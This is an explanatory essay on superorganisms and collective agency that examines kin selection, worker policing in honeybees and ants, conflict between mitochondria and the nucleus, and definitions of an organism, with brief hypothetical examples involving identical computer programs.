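# Superorganisms and collective agents: whether full commitment to a common goal makes many agents one

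## The claim and what it would take to show it

A superorganism is a group of organisms so closely integrated that biologists treat it as one organism. The standard examples are colonies of ants, termites, honeybees and some wasps, in which one or a few individuals reproduce while the rest, mostly sterile workers, forage, build, defend the nest and raise the brood. The related term "collective agent" covers any group that one can treat as having its own goals and acting on them. Candidates include firms, courts, ant colonies and groups of AI programs. Biologists and philosophers disagree about what kind of integration a superorganism requires.

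One answer is commitment. On this account a group is a superorganism when its members are fully committed to a common goal, whether or not they descend from a common ancestor, and such a group is a single agent. An ant colony would owe its unity to workers that serve the colony without reserve. That the workers are sisters would matter only because sisterhood is one way of getting workers like that. Step by step, the argument goes:

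1. A member is fully committed to a common goal if it ranks outcomes only by that goal, whatever happens to the member itself.
2. A group is a superorganism if all its members are fully committed to the same common goal.
3. Common ancestry can produce full commitment, but other things can produce it too.
4. A superorganism is a single agent.
5. Therefore a group of fully committed members is a single agent, whatever their ancestry.

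No single work appears to state the claim in this form. It combines two ideas. The biologists David Queller and Joan Strassmann define an organism by high cooperation and low conflict among its parts, and do not require the parts to be kin. According to Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala's summary on the forum LessWrong, Carl Shulman describes groups of software copies of human minds that share a goal and accept deletion for the good of the group. Queller and Strassmann's definition concerns how parts behave rather than what they want, and Shulman writes about copied minds rather than groups in general. The claim that any fully committed group is one agent goes beyond both ideas.

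The argument also conflates what a superorganism is, what causes one to form, and whether being one makes the group a single agent. These questions need different evidence. The definition in premise 2 fails if some group of fully committed members is badly integrated. If it is read more strongly, so that commitment unites every superorganism ("if and only if" rather than "if"), it also fails if some well-integrated group has members who are not fully committed. The causal claim about ancestry is easier to establish, because one good case of full commitment among non-relatives would be enough. Evidence that kinship matters in ants could not refute it. Whether a superorganism is a single agent depends heavily on what "agent" means.

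### Where the word comes from

The biological idea goes back to the American entomologist William Morton Wheeler. In *The Ant-Colony as an Organism*, a lecture he gave in August 1910 and published the next year, he argued that the colony is literally "a true organism". He defined an organism as a coordinated system of activities directed at getting food, producing offspring, and protecting itself and them. As evidence that an ant colony fits this definition, he noted that it behaves as a unit and resists merging with other colonies. The queen, males and virgin females correspond to an animal's germ line (the cells that produce eggs and sperm), and the sterile workers and soldiers correspond to the rest of the body. If someone removes the workers from a young colony, a queen with enough stored fat will raise new ones.

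The word "superorganism" does not occur in that lecture, although *The Superorganism Revisited* (Wenseleers, 2009) credits it to the 1911 text. *Superorganismality and caste differentiation as points of no return* (Boomsma and Gawne, 2018) places it in Wheeler's later writings and cites a 1928 work. *Revising the Superorganism* (Canciani, Arnellos and Moreno, 2019) also cites a 1920 article, which appears to be Wheeler's earliest use of the word.

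Wheeler's definition requires neither kinship nor commitment, and some of his own examples include colony members that are not kin. Amazon ants of the genus *Polyergus* kidnap the young of other species. The captives hatch in the amazons' nest, then dig it, nurse the amazon brood and feed the amazon workers, who can eat only from the captives' mouths. Wheeler counted such a mixed colony as a compound organism. This supports the view that shared ancestry is unnecessary, but it is an awkward case for the view that commitment makes many agents one. The captives work for the colony about as thoroughly as daughters would, so an observer would find it hard to tell commitment from capture. Yet Wheeler described the parasite as constraining its host, and the captives' labour does nothing for their own lineage.

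Later definitions differ. Sgolastra (2025), in *Understanding Stress Response in Superorganisms*, includes ancestry, defining a superorganism as a group of "genetically related individuals functioning as a collective unit". Boomsma and Gawne want to return to Wheeler's criterion of physically distinct castes, with workers that stay unmated for life, because they think only this criterion identifies an irreversible evolutionary step. Wenseleers makes the suppression of conflict within the colony a key requirement. The closest this literature comes to the commitment account is a 1989 remark by the biologist Ross Crozier, quoted by Wenseleers, that people had once likened colonies to animal bodies because of "the devotion of their constituent members to the common good". Crozier thought research on conflict inside colonies had put an end to this view.

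Adopting Sgolastra's definition would refute the claim too easily, by stipulating that unrelated members can never form a superorganism. It is more useful to read premise 2 as a proposal about which property explains why some groups hold together as organisms do. On that reading, kinship is a serious alternative to full commitment to a common goal.

### Relatedness and Hamilton's rule

The ancestry account rests on a piece of arithmetic from the biologist W. D. Hamilton. Relatedness, written *r*, measures how much likelier than a random member of the population another individual is to carry one's own genes. The scale gives a random member 0 and a clone 1; in ordinary two-parent species full siblings score 1/2 and half-siblings 1/4. Hamilton's rule says that natural selection favours a gene for helping when

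*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the number of offspring the helper forgoes and *b* is the number of extra offspring the recipient has because of the help. Suppose an animal gives up 2 offspring and its full brother thereby raises 5 more. Then *rb* is 1/2 × 5 = 2.5, which exceeds 2, and the gene spreads. For a half-brother *rb* is only 1.25 and the gene dies out.

If a worker's mother mates with one male for life, the brood the worker helps raise are her full siblings, on average as closely related to her as her own offspring would be (one half in both cases). She then passes on more of her genes by helping than by breeding as soon as she can rear slightly more than one sibling for each offspring forgone. If the mother mates with many males, most of the brood are half-siblings, and the worker has to rear nearly two for each offspring forgone to pass on as many genes as she would by breeding. This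 is why mating habits matter so much to the theory. Boomsma and Gawne argue that strictly monogamous parents were a necessary but not sufficient condition for every origin of permanent worker castes in the ants, bees, wasps and termites. They compare this to an animal body growing from a single fertilised egg, so that all its cells start out as near-copies.

The same arithmetic shows when relatives have a common goal, in the sense that evolution makes organisms act as if they had goals, though no ant computes *r*. Suppose each of two sisters counts her own offspring at full value and her sister's at *r*, and that one of them will have 4 offspring and the other none. Ordinary sisters (*r* = 1/2) disagree about which outcome is better, because each scores it 4 if the offspring are her own and 2 if they are her sister's. Clones (*r* = 1) score both outcomes 4. In general, only the total number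 of offspring matters to clones, so they rank all such outcomes alike.

The disagreement can also disappear if neither sister can breed and both can only rear their monogamous mother's brood. They then have equal stakes in that brood and nothing to compete over, even at *r* = 1/2. I think this is the strongest form of the ancestry account. Kinship gives the worker a stake in the colony's offspring, and once she has no other way to reproduce, that stake is the only one she has.

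Some biologists reject this order of causes. Nowak and colleagues, as Sgolastra reports, hold that high relatedness is more likely a consequence of colony life than its cause, and that advantages in competing for nest sites and food came first. Wenseleers replies to such arguments that nearly all the major insights into insect cooperation and conflict over fifty years came from kin selection, while granting that the rival mathematics of group selection is also valid. This dispute has limited bearing on the commitment account, because even if Nowak and colleagues are right, they have not identified an insect superorganism founded by unrelated individuals. Evidence for other routes has to come from elsewhere, such as the first complex cell, which arose when unrelated cells merged.

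### What "committed" can mean

Full commitment, as premise 1 defines it, is a fact about preferences. Biologists who write about commitment in colonies usually mean irreversible commitment, where a member cannot leave its role or live outside the group, whatever it wants. Canciani and colleagues note, for example, that individual honeybees cannot survive outside the colony. But a member that cannot leave may still have interests of its own. Boomsma and Gawne make this point about the first complex cell, whose formerly independent parts kept distinct reproductive interests even after they could no longer reproduce apart. Conversely, a copied mind might be free to run on any computer and still accept deletion for the sake of the group.

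In the philosophy of collective action, a joint commitment is an obligation that members of a group owe each other and that none of them can cancel alone. If two people agree to walk to the next village together and one turns back without a word, the other has grounds for complaint, even if both would privately rather be at home. A joint commitment can therefore bind people who do not much want the goal. Members who are fully committed to a goal may also owe each other nothing.

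Computer scientists draw a related distinction. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Evolutionary biology offers new perspectives on designing AI* describes a panel where one speaker, Larson, separated coalitions, which are sub-groups of agents working together toward a goal, from teams, which are coalitions that act for the good of the group as a whole. A team in this sense comes close to full commitment, but it may still fall short, because members who ordinarily act for the group might not do so if it required their own destruction.

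A common goal is one state of the world that all members want, described without reference to who wants it. A self-referring goal, such as "that I survive", refers to its holder. Suppose A and B are identical programs on two machines beside a reservoir, and there is power for only one machine. Only A's machine can close the floodgate. The numbers below show how much each program wants each outcome.

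| Program and goal | Only A has power; gate closes | Only B has power; valley floods |
|---|---:|---:|
| A: "that I keep running" | 1 | 0 |
| B: "that I keep running" | 0 | 1 |
| A: "that the valley stays dry" | 1 | 0 |
| B: "that the valley stays dry" | 1 | 0 |

Programs A and B have identical code, but if each has the goal "that I keep running", they are in total conflict, because whatever one gains the other loses. If the goal is instead "that the valley stays dry", B will switch itself off to give A the power. So even perfect similarity between members does not establish a common goal.

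### What "one agent" can mean

In evolutionary biology, a group counts as one individual if natural selection shapes it as a unit. David Sloan Wilson and Elliott Sober revived the superorganism on this basis in 1989. According to Canciani and colleagues, Wilson and Sober held that a colony qualifies when selection between colonies outweighs selection among members within each colony. Canciani and colleagues think this leaves out half of what Wheeler meant, since he was also interested in the colony's physiology, meaning the interactions that hold it together from day to day. The criterion also makes a colony an agent only in a modest sense, because even an oak tree is a unit of selection.

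In a more demanding sense, taken from decision theory, a group is one agent if a single utility function predicts what the whole group will do. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome for how much an agent wants it, as the table does for A and B. The test is meaningful only if the function is reasonably simple, because a sufficiently contrived function will fit any behaviour. Even if one simple function predicts the group's behaviour well, a description using many utility functions may predict it equally well. The essay *a phylogeny of agents* points out that an economist could describe an ant colony as a market, with pheromone trails as prices that draw workers to rich food sources, where a biologist sees a single superorganism pursuing survival and reproduction.

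The third sense requires the group itself to have consistent views and aims. A court meets this requirement to some degree. It issues rulings, treats them as binding in later cases, and must explain any conflicts between them, although individual judges may still disagree with them. Courts don't fit the evolutionary sense well, however. Ant colonies seem a poor fit for this third sense, even if they are units of selection.

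Full commitment affects some of these senses more than others. It fixes what the members want, but not what they believe or what they expect of each other. In a variant of the reservoir example, both programs have power and a control over the same gate. Both want the valley dry, but A believes the flood will come from upstream and closes the gate, while B believes the water is already trapped behind it and opens it again. The gate goes up and down all night, though neither program has a selfish motive. Even if the programs agree about the water, their expectations of each other can cause trouble. An agent's best response is the choice that does best by its own utility function, given what the others do. Two programs can each be making a best response and still do worse than if both switched to another plan. In Altair and Sotala's summary, Shulman's copies share their knowledge as well as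 their goal, which is much more than premise 2 requires.

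## Honeybee and ant colonies: close kin who still have conflicts

A honeybee colony consists of one queen, tens of thousands of female workers and, in season, some males. The queen lays nearly all the eggs. Workers never mate, and they change jobs as they age. According to Canciani and colleagues, a young worker nurses the brood and feeds the queen, later builds comb and turns nectar into honey, and finally leaves the nest to forage. The bees adjust this workforce without any bee having an overview of it. When nectar is short, the bees that process it crowd towards the entrance, so a returning forager unloads quickly. Quick unloading makes her dance more intensely, which sends out more foragers. When nectar piles up, foragers have to wait, and they switch to a different dance that turns other workers into processors. Strassmann and Queller (2007), in *Insect Societies as Divided Organisms*,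 take such coordination as compelling evidence that a colony is an organism, though its parts move about separately. They also list conflicts among those parts, nearly all of which concern reproduction.

### How closely related the workers are

In ants, bees and wasps, males hatch from unfertilised eggs and carry a single set of genes, so all of a male's sperm are genetically identical. A worker gets half her genes from her father and half from the queen. Full sisters get the same genes from their father and, on average, share half of the genes they get from the queen, so their relatedness is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. Sisters with different fathers share genes only through the queen, so their relatedness is 1/4.

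If the queen mates with *n* unrelated males who father equal shares of the brood, two workers picked at random have the same father with probability 1/*n*. Their average relatedness is then

*r* = 1/4 + 1/(2*n*)

which is 0.75 for one male and 0.30 for ten. According to Ratnieks and Visscher, in *Worker policing in the honeybee* (1989), honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males, so an average pair of workers is barely more closely related than half-siblings in an ordinary two-parent species.

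Although workers cannot mate, they have ovaries and can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker could therefore help to raise her own sons, the sons of other workers, or the queen's sons, who are her brothers. Her relatedness to another worker's son is half her relatedness to that worker. Her relatedness to a brother is 1/4 however many males the queen mates with, because he has no father.

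| Males the queen mates with | Another worker | Own son | Another worker's son | Queen's son |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.275 | 0.50 | 0.1375 | 0.25 |

A worker is always more closely related to her own sons than to the queen's sons or other workers' sons. She is more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's if the queen has mated once, but less closely if the queen has mated more than twice. Other things being equal, a honeybee worker therefore passes on the most genes by laying eggs herself and destroying every other worker's eggs.

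Each worker behaves as if its goal were to put its own sons first. Because this goal refers to the worker itself, any two workers favour different males, just as two identical programs would clash if each had the goal of keeping itself running. A worker fully committed to the colony would not care whose sons it raised, but even a relatedness of 0.75 does not make workers indifferent.

### Worker policing

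Biologists call it worker policing when workers stop each other from reproducing, usually by eating eggs. Lecture slides by Ratnieks, in *Male Production*, describe how he and Visscher tested for it in honeybees. They took male eggs laid by queens and others from queenless colonies, where workers lay freely. They placed both kinds in neighbouring cells of one comb, then put the comb into another colony, behind a mesh that let workers through but kept that colony's queen out. Within an hour, many of the worker-laid eggs were gone, while queen-laid eggs remained. All 15 colonies discriminated against the worker-laid eggs.

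Experiments that transplant eggs overstate how many of the queen's own eggs workers normally kill. According to the abstract of *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs*, bees in earlier transplant experiments killed about 98% of worker-laid eggs but also about half of the queen-laid ones. When the researchers left queen-laid eggs in place, workers wrongly removed only 9.6% from male cells and 4.1% from worker cells over two days, and the queen refilled most of the emptied cells.

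Very few workers' sons reach adulthood. Visscher (1989), in *A quantitative study of worker reproduction in honey bee colonies*, counted them using a recessive gene for pale body colour. His queens carried two copies of the gene and their mates carried none, so all the queens' sons were pale, while half the workers' sons had the normal colour. After screening thousands of males, he estimated that about one in a thousand was a worker's son.

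That figure could mean either that workers rarely lay or that they lay and then lose their eggs. To find out, Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, chose four full-sized colonies in which the queen had a different version of an enzyme from most of her workers. For its first day an egg contains only its mother's version, so he could recognise many worker-laid eggs. Of 413 male eggs collected within two hours of laying, 8 could not have been the queen's, compared with only 4 of 1,549 collected after a night. He also placed 92 worker-laid eggs in two of the colonies and counted them every 15 minutes. They disappeared fast enough to halve their number in under half an hour. Allowing for eggs already eaten, and for workers with the same version of the enzyme as the queen, he estimated that workers lay about 7% of male eggs.

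The 7% estimate is based on twelve eggs, and Visscher warns against treating it as exact, since the data fit anything from about 4% to 14%. But even if workers lay only 4% of the eggs, that is about forty times their share of adult males, so policing clearly removes most of the eggs workers lay.

Visscher estimates that only about 0.01% of honeybee workers lay eggs, or three or four bees in a colony of 35,000. Deterrence explains this at least as well as near-total commitment to the colony does, since a worker gains little by laying an egg that other bees will eat. Ratnieks describes a comparison of nine wasp species and the honeybee in which fewer workers laid eggs where policing destroyed a larger share of workers' eggs.

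Colonies without a queen offer a partial test of what workers do when policing stops. If a honeybee colony loses its queen and fails to raise another, its workers usually stop eating each other's eggs, many begin to lay, and the colony raises a last batch of males before it dies. *Worker policing persists in a hopelessly queenless honey bee colony (Apis mellifera)* describes one colony that kept policing to the end. Egg-laying in queenless colonies does not prove that the workers were selfish all along, because males are the only offspring such a colony can still produce, so a fully committed worker might lay too.

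Strassmann and Queller report a comparison of queenless colonies across bee and wasp species. No more than 40% of workers laid eggs in any species studied. The share was lower in species whose workers were more closely related, and relatedness explained 62% of the variation. Kinship seems to reduce selfishness when coercion is weaker, but not eliminate it.

The effect of kinship on male production reverses when a queen is present. Ratnieks summarises a study of 109 species of ants, bees and wasps. On average, workers' sons made up only 0.14% of males in species where workers are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, and 14% in species where they are more closely related to other workers' sons. *Workers dominate male production in the neotropical bumblebee Bombus wilmattae*, a genetic study, estimates the share at about 85% in that species, although at least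 four of the five colonies still had a queen. Closer kinship among workers can weaken the policing that keeps them from reproducing.

Relatedness is probably not the only reason for policing. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* also considers the efficiency hypothesis, that policing evolves because workers who lay eggs do less work for the colony. Cape honeybees help separate the two explanations, because their workers can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into females, and other workers are as closely related to those females as to the queen's daughters. Pirk, Neumann and Ratnieks found that Cape bees still police. They may do so to protect the colony's output, which would be closer to what the commitment account requires, or they may have inherited the habit from ancestors in which relatedness favoured it. In either case, the workers whose eggs they eat were not fully committed.

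### Conflicts over queens and sex ratios

Ant workers can be in conflict with their queen even if they lay no eggs. If the queen has mated once, a worker is related by 3/4 to her sisters and by 1/4 to her brothers, so she does best if the colony invests three times as much in new queens as in males. The queen is equally related to her sons and daughters and does best with equal investment. Strassmann and Queller recount that in the ant *Formica exsecta*, queens that have mated once lay the same proportion of male eggs as queens that have mated several times. But the workers of once-mated queens kill many of the male larvae, which wastes the resources the colony used to produce them.

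Potential queens also compete with each other. When a honeybee colony is about to divide, it raises several new queens, and the first to emerge stings her rivals to death in their cells. Most social insects limit this contest by giving only a few larvae the food they would need to become queens. Stingless bees of the genus *Melipona* feed all female larvae alike, so each larva apparently determines its own caste. Between 5% and 20% of them become queens, far more than a colony can use. The workers kill the surplus, and the colony loses that share of its potential workforce. Strassmann and Queller suspect that the danger of such contests also explains why leafcutter ants of the genus *Atta*, whose colonies can have millions of workers, keep no spare queen, so a colony dies out when its only queen dies.

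### Boomsma on irreversible commitment

Honeybee workers are now only distantly related to one another, but Boomsma argues that they evolved when queens mated with only one male. Bourke (2023) describes this account in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* before disputing parts of it. In this account, a founding pair commits for life. In termites the male stays with the queen, while in ants, bees and wasps the queen mates only at the start of her adult life. A daughter who stays at home then raises only full siblings, so by Hamilton's rule selection favours helping as soon as she can raise slightly more siblings than the number of offspring she gives up.

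If that remains true for enough generations, selection favours daughters who help unconditionally. They develop as workers from the larval stage and can no longer mate, and neither they nor their descendants can go back to founding their own nests. After that, queens can take more mates and the workers still cannot leave. Twyman and Gardner (2025), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, say it is widely accepted that permanent worker castes arose only in lineages where queens mated once, and that mating with many males came later.

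A honeybee worker cannot mate or live alone, so her commitment to the colony is irreversible. It is not the full commitment in the claim, because she still passes on more genes by replacing the queen's sons with her own. Shared ancestry made her inability to leave possible, but it did not give her and her nestmates a common goal. If a honeybee colony is a superorganism, then full commitment, as premise 2 uses the term, cannot be what unites every superorganism. The workforce is not fully committed even if only one bee in ten thousand lays eggs, because a worker who refrains to avoid having her egg eaten still has a reproductive interest in having a son. The weaker reading of the premise, that fully committed members are enough to make a superorganism, is unaffected, because honeybee workers are not fully committed and so cannot test it.

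Bourke agrees with Boomsma that lifetime monogamy removes conflict over whether to help. He thinks it leaves two others in place:

- A larva that becomes a worker lets a sister become a queen instead. It then gets nieces and nephews, to whom it is related by 1/4 (3/8 in ants, bees and wasps), in place of offspring at 1/2. *Melipona* larvae behave as this arithmetic would suggest, but in most species adults control the food and the larvae have little choice.
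- A worker who could still mate might one day replace the queen. For her the exchange is even, offspring for siblings. The old queen, however, would get grandchildren in place of children, and the other workers would get nieces and nephews in place of siblings.

Workers' chance of replacing the queen could have slowed the evolution of sterile castes. In small early colonies, the queen was likely to die while her workers were still alive, and each worker had few competitors to replace her, so workers could benefit from keeping the ability to mate. Boomsma rules this out, holding that permanent castes evolved only in closed groups, which no new genes entered after the founding. Bourke doubts that the evidence establishes this. Workers in bumblebees and some wasps still have the organ in which queens store sperm, and few ant lineages have completely lost their workers' ovaries. He takes this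 as a sign that workers may have lost their reproductive abilities gradually, and that closure may have been a result of that process.

Boomsma also regards conflict in established colonies as minor, because he thinks it affects how a colony divides its resources but not how well it gathers them. Bourke gives two counterexamples in which colony growth suffers. Larvae that turn themselves into queens shrink the workforce, and workers that expect to lay male eggs may do less work. He also suggests that resolving such conflicts allowed colonies to become larger and more productive, which favoured permanent workers. If he is right, policing and similar controls helped to create irreversible commitment. Bourke does not dispute that such colonies began as families, so the disagreement does not support a route to such commitment without kinship.

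### When a colony can be treated as one agent

These conflicts make it unclear whether to treat a colony as a single agent. In *Capturing the superorganism* (2009), Gardner and Grafen worked out when evolutionary theory justifies doing so. They imagine each group as an agent that chooses its traits to maximise its expected reproductive success, then ask whether this picture correctly predicts which genes will spread.

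The answer depends on an equation by George Price that divides the expected change in a gene's frequency into two parts:

change = cov(*w*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ) + average of cov(*w*ᵢⱼ, *p*ᵢⱼ) within groups

Here *w*ᵢ is the expected reproductive success of group *i*, *p*ᵢ is the frequency of the gene in that group, and *w*ᵢⱼ and *p*ᵢⱼ are the same quantities for member *j* of the group. A covariance (cov) is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. The first term measures selection between groups, and the second measures selection among members of the same group.

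Suppose four animals live in two groups of two, and one of them carries a gene for cheating. The cheat has 3 offspring and its groupmate has none, while the two animals in the other group have 2 each. If offspring inherit their parent's type, cheats rise from 25% of the population to 3 in 7, or 43%, even though the cheat's group produced fewer offspring than the other. Now suppose that something forces the members of each group to reproduce equally, with the group totals unchanged. The cheat then has 1.5 of the 7 offspring on average, and cheats fall to 21% of the population. Someone who looked only at the group totals would predict a decline in cheats in both cases, and would be right only in the second.

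Gardner and Grafen show that selection within groups disappears in two situations. In a clonal group, all members carry the same genes, so no gene can spread at another's expense within the group. When competition within the group is completely repressed, members may differ genetically, but all have the same expected reproductive success. To test the view of a group as a single agent, Gardner and Grafen list six correspondences between the group doing the best it can and how selection acts on its genes. For example, if every group is already doing the best it can, no new gene can spread.

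All six correspondences hold for clonal groups, but only four hold under complete repression of competition. The other two can fail because a better way of running the group may require several members to have a new gene, and a rare gene may never occur in enough of them at once. Clonal groups avoid this problem because if one member has the gene, they all do. If members differ genetically and can also compete, none of the six holds in general. Gardner and Grafen therefore reject Wilson and Sober's looser test, which requires only that selection between colonies outweigh selection within them.

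Members of a clone have the same evolutionary interest, so common ancestry gives them something like a common goal. Members of a policed group can keep different interests, but repression stops them from acting on those interests at the group's expense. Gardner and Grafen think honeybee policing comes close enough to complete repression that most colony-level traits can be understood as serving the colony's reproduction. So a group can come close to being one agent, in this evolutionary sense, by controlling members who are not fully committed to its goal. A clone can be one agent in this sense without any sterile members, and a colony of sterile workers may still be in conflict over its sex ratio.

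Policing is hard to explain as an adaptation for the good of the colony. On Gardner and Grafen's analysis, a group has adaptations of its own only once selection within it has stopped, and policing helps stop it. Workers must therefore have evolved to police through selection on individuals, for example because they are more closely related to brothers than to nephews.

Gardner and Grafen's model does not separate queens from workers. Twyman and Gardner add this division, with one queen and workers who never reproduce. All six correspondences then hold, whether the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both determine what the colony does. This result fits Boomsma's account, in which relatedness between queen and workers no longer has to be high once castes have evolved and workers cannot reproduce, so queens can take many mates if that makes the colony more productive.

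Few real colonies meet the model's conditions. Twyman and Gardner note that one queen monopolises reproduction completely only in some stingless bees and some ants. If workers lay eggs that survive, or if there are several queens, selection acts within the colony again and all six correspondences fail as exact results. In honeybees, one male in a thousand is a worker's son, so treating the colony as a single agent is at best a good approximation. Twyman and Gardner also leave out differences between the sexes, so their model omits the sex-ratio conflict that leads *Formica exsecta* workers to kill their brothers.

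Relatedness must also stay above zero if the workers' genes influence the colony. Sterile workers pass on no genes themselves, so selection can improve their behaviour only if the queen carries copies of the genes behind it. In an amazon ant colony, genes that make a captive a better nurse for amazon brood do not reach the next generation through the amazon queen, so selection among amazon colonies cannot refine them. This would be true even if the captives were wholly devoted to the colony.

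## Organisms built from unrelated parts

Unlike an amazon ant's captives, unrelated organisms can evolve to become better partners if both of them reproduce, and especially if they reproduce together. The cells of animals, plants and fungi arose from such a partnership. They get most of their energy from mitochondria, small bodies whose ancestors were free-living bacteria. Chloroplasts, in which plants carry out photosynthesis, descend from a different group of bacteria. Queller and Strassmann point out in *Problems of multi-species organisms* (2016) that these mergers show members of different species can become one organism. The mergers are the strongest biological case for leaving ancestry out of the definition of an organism.

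### How a bacterium became part of a cell

Nobody knows exactly how the merger began, but a plausible sequence is:

1. A bacterium got inside another microbe and multiplied there. According to *Inheritance through the cytoplasm*, the host may have captured it, or it may have infected the host or escaped digestion.
2. When the host divided, both daughter cells received some of the bacteria. This was already a form of inheritance, though the cell had no special mechanism for it.
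3. Shared inheritance changed which mutations could spread. A bacterium that weakened its host left fewer cells for its own descendants to live in, and a host that kept its bacteria healthy passed the benefit on to its own offspring.
4. The bacteria stopped spreading by infection. *Inheritance through the cytoplasm* describes an experiment on microbes that could either infect new hosts or pass to a host's offspring. They evolved a stronger tendency towards inheritance in host populations that kept growing than in populations that had stopped.
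5. The partners lost the ability to live apart. Many of the bacterium's genes moved to the nucleus and others disappeared, while the host came to depend on the bacterium for energy.

By the last step, both partners were irreversibly committed. If a cell reproduces only by dividing, neither partner's line can continue without the other's. Each still evolves as if its goal were to have descendants of its own, a self-referring goal, but the two goals now favour the same outcomes. This alignment does not require either partner to be fully committed to the cell. It ends if either partner gains a separate way to reproduce, as the nucleus does through sex.

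### Conflict between mitochondria and the nucleus

A cell contains many mitochondria, and they can compete with each other. *Selection against Heteroplasmy Explains the Evolution of Uniparental Inheritance of Mitochondria* describes how a mutation that speeds up the copying of mitochondrial DNA but reduces the energy released can spread within a cell even though it harms the cell. Sex increases this danger because the fusion of egg and sperm could bring together two competing populations of mitochondria.

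In most species only one parent, usually the mother, passes on mitochondria. The leading explanation for decades has been that this stops selfish mitochondria from spreading. *Dynamics of mitochondrial inheritance in the evolution of binary mating types* also considers a rival explanation, that it helps natural selection remove harmful mutations. *Modes and mechanisms for the inheritance of mitochondria and plastids* notes increasingly common reports of exceptions, in which animals inherit some mitochondria from their fathers.

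Inheritance through the mother creates a new conflict. Suppose a plant produces 100 seeds and its pollen fathers another 100 on other plants. A mutation in its mitochondria then destroys the pollen, and the plant uses the saved resources to produce 110 seeds. Mitochondria pass only into the seeds the plant itself produces, so they now reach 110 instead of 100. A gene in the nucleus reaches half the seeds the plant produces and half those it fathers, so its total falls from 100 to 55.

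This conflict occurs in real plants, where many mitochondrial mutations cause male sterility and many nuclear genes have evolved that restore male fertility. Queller and Strassmann give several reasons why the nucleus usually prevails. It has far more genes in which a useful countermeasure can arise, while mitochondrial genomes are small and tend to degrade. Mitochondria also cannot act differently in male and female tissues if conditions inside the cells are the same in both.

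Mitochondria are not fully committed to the cell, since selection still favours those that reduce a plant's pollen if the plant then makes a few more seeds. The nucleated cell shows that an organism's parts need not be related, but it is not the example of full commitment among non-relatives needed to support the claim that such commitment makes many agents one.

### Queller and Strassmann's definition

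Queller and Strassmann (2009), in *Beyond society*, propose defining an organism by the near-unanimous cooperation of its parts. The parts cooperate extensively and have very little conflict, so the whole has adaptations that the parts' own adaptations seldom disrupt. Only actual conflict counts against organism status, so a honeybee colony can qualify even though its workers' reproductive interests differ.

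Cooperation and conflict are separate axes in this scheme. In *What is the meaning of 'one'?* (2009), a press release from Rice University, Strassmann explains that the opposite of high cooperation is an absence of cooperation, which need not involve conflict. The two axes give four kinds of group:

| | Little conflict | Much conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Much cooperation** | Organisms: honeybee colony; cell and mitochondria | Societies: human city; bean plants and the bacteria that supply them with nitrogen |
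| **Little cooperation** | Simple groups: clone of ordinary aphids; buffalo and cattle egrets | Competitors: lion and gazelle |

The aphids are a problem for premise 2. Members of a clone share a goal as closely as relatedness allows, but ordinary aphids on a stem do little for one another, so they form only a simple group. Some other aphid species have evolved cooperation within the clone, and Queller and Strassmann count those clones as organisms. An organism can therefore evolve from a simple group whose members begin to cooperate, or from a society whose members come into less conflict, as Queller and Strassmann think happened in honeybees.

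*Beyond society* also lists traits that biologists often use to define organisms but that the definition does not require. Most of the following counterexamples come from Queller and Strassmann's slides, *What is an organism?*:

- **Physical contact.** Honeybees fly about separately.
- **Indivisibility.** A honeybee colony can split into two.
- **Clonality or high relatedness.** In some deep-sea anglerfish, the male fuses permanently with an unrelated female.
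- **Development from a single cell.** Separate amoebae of the slime mould *Dictyostelium* gather to form one body.
- **Membership of one species.** A lichen combines a fungus with algae or bacteria.
- **Joint transmission to offspring.** Each generation of bobtail squid acquires its light-producing bacteria from the sea.
- **Joint descent over evolutionary time.** The partners in a lichen do not always split into new species together.
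- **Separate reproductive cells.** Many plants form flowers from ordinary growing tissue.

High relatedness and joint transmission may still explain why the parts of an organism cooperate. The slides treat them as causes of cooperation and so leave them out of the definition.

By 2016 Queller and Strassmann had added a condition that each part must have evolved to benefit its partners. Without it, a cuckoo chick and the bird that feeds it might count as one organism, since the bird works hard for the chick. The condition also excludes the amazon colony that Wheeler accepted, because the captives' helpfulness evolved to benefit their own relatives. This resolves the earlier difficulty of telling commitment from capture, but identifying an organism now requires knowing how its parts' behaviour evolved, as well as how they behave now.

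### Fraternal and egalitarian organisms

Queller distinguishes two routes to becoming an organism, fraternal and egalitarian. Fraternal organisms form from similar parts, such as the cells of a body or the bees in a colony. The parts initially benefit from working in larger numbers, and kinship limits conflict between them. Egalitarian organisms form from different parts, such as a nucleus and mitochondria. The parts benefit from combining different abilities, and their dependence on each other limits conflict.

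Evolution comes closer to producing full commitment among relatives than between species, because a part can sacrifice more for its relatives. A sterile worker bee can pass on copies of her genes through the queen. Between species, relatedness is zero, so the benefit term *rb* in Hamilton's rule is zero however large the benefit, and selection cannot favour giving up reproduction for a partner. Each partner in an egalitarian organism must therefore keep reproducing, although the partners need not benefit equally.

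Sexual reproduction makes almost every animal partly egalitarian, because it combines genes from two parents that are usually unrelated. When a parent makes eggs or sperm, each of its two copies of a gene normally has an equal chance of reaching an offspring. A gene therefore usually leaves the most copies by helping the whole body reproduce. Some genes get into more than their share of eggs or sperm, and other genes may then evolve to suppress them.

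Partners that are inherited together can still come into conflict. Bacteria of the genus *Buchnera* live in special cells inside aphids and supply nutrients missing from the aphids' food. They pass from mother to offspring, neither partner can survive alone, and researchers have found little or no conflict between them. Queller and Strassmann count the pair as one organism. *Wolbachia* bacteria also pass mainly through their hosts' eggs, but in some woodlice they turn males, which cannot transmit them, into females. *Wolbachia* sometimes move between hosts and have kept more of their ability to evolve than *Buchnera* have. Queller and Strassmann suggest that this gives them more power in conflicts with their hosts.

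### Animals and their gut microbes

Some biologists argue that an animal and all its microbes, together called a holobiont, form one organism. Queller and Strassmann doubted this in 2016, at least for animals with diverse gut microbes. These microbes mostly do not pass from parent to offspring. The mix can change quickly with the host's diet, and many gut microbes of invertebrates spend much of their time outside the host. Queller and Strassmann therefore think the microbes are unlikely to be "fully committed to a host". Having so many species together also creates more opportunities for one to gain at the expense of the others.

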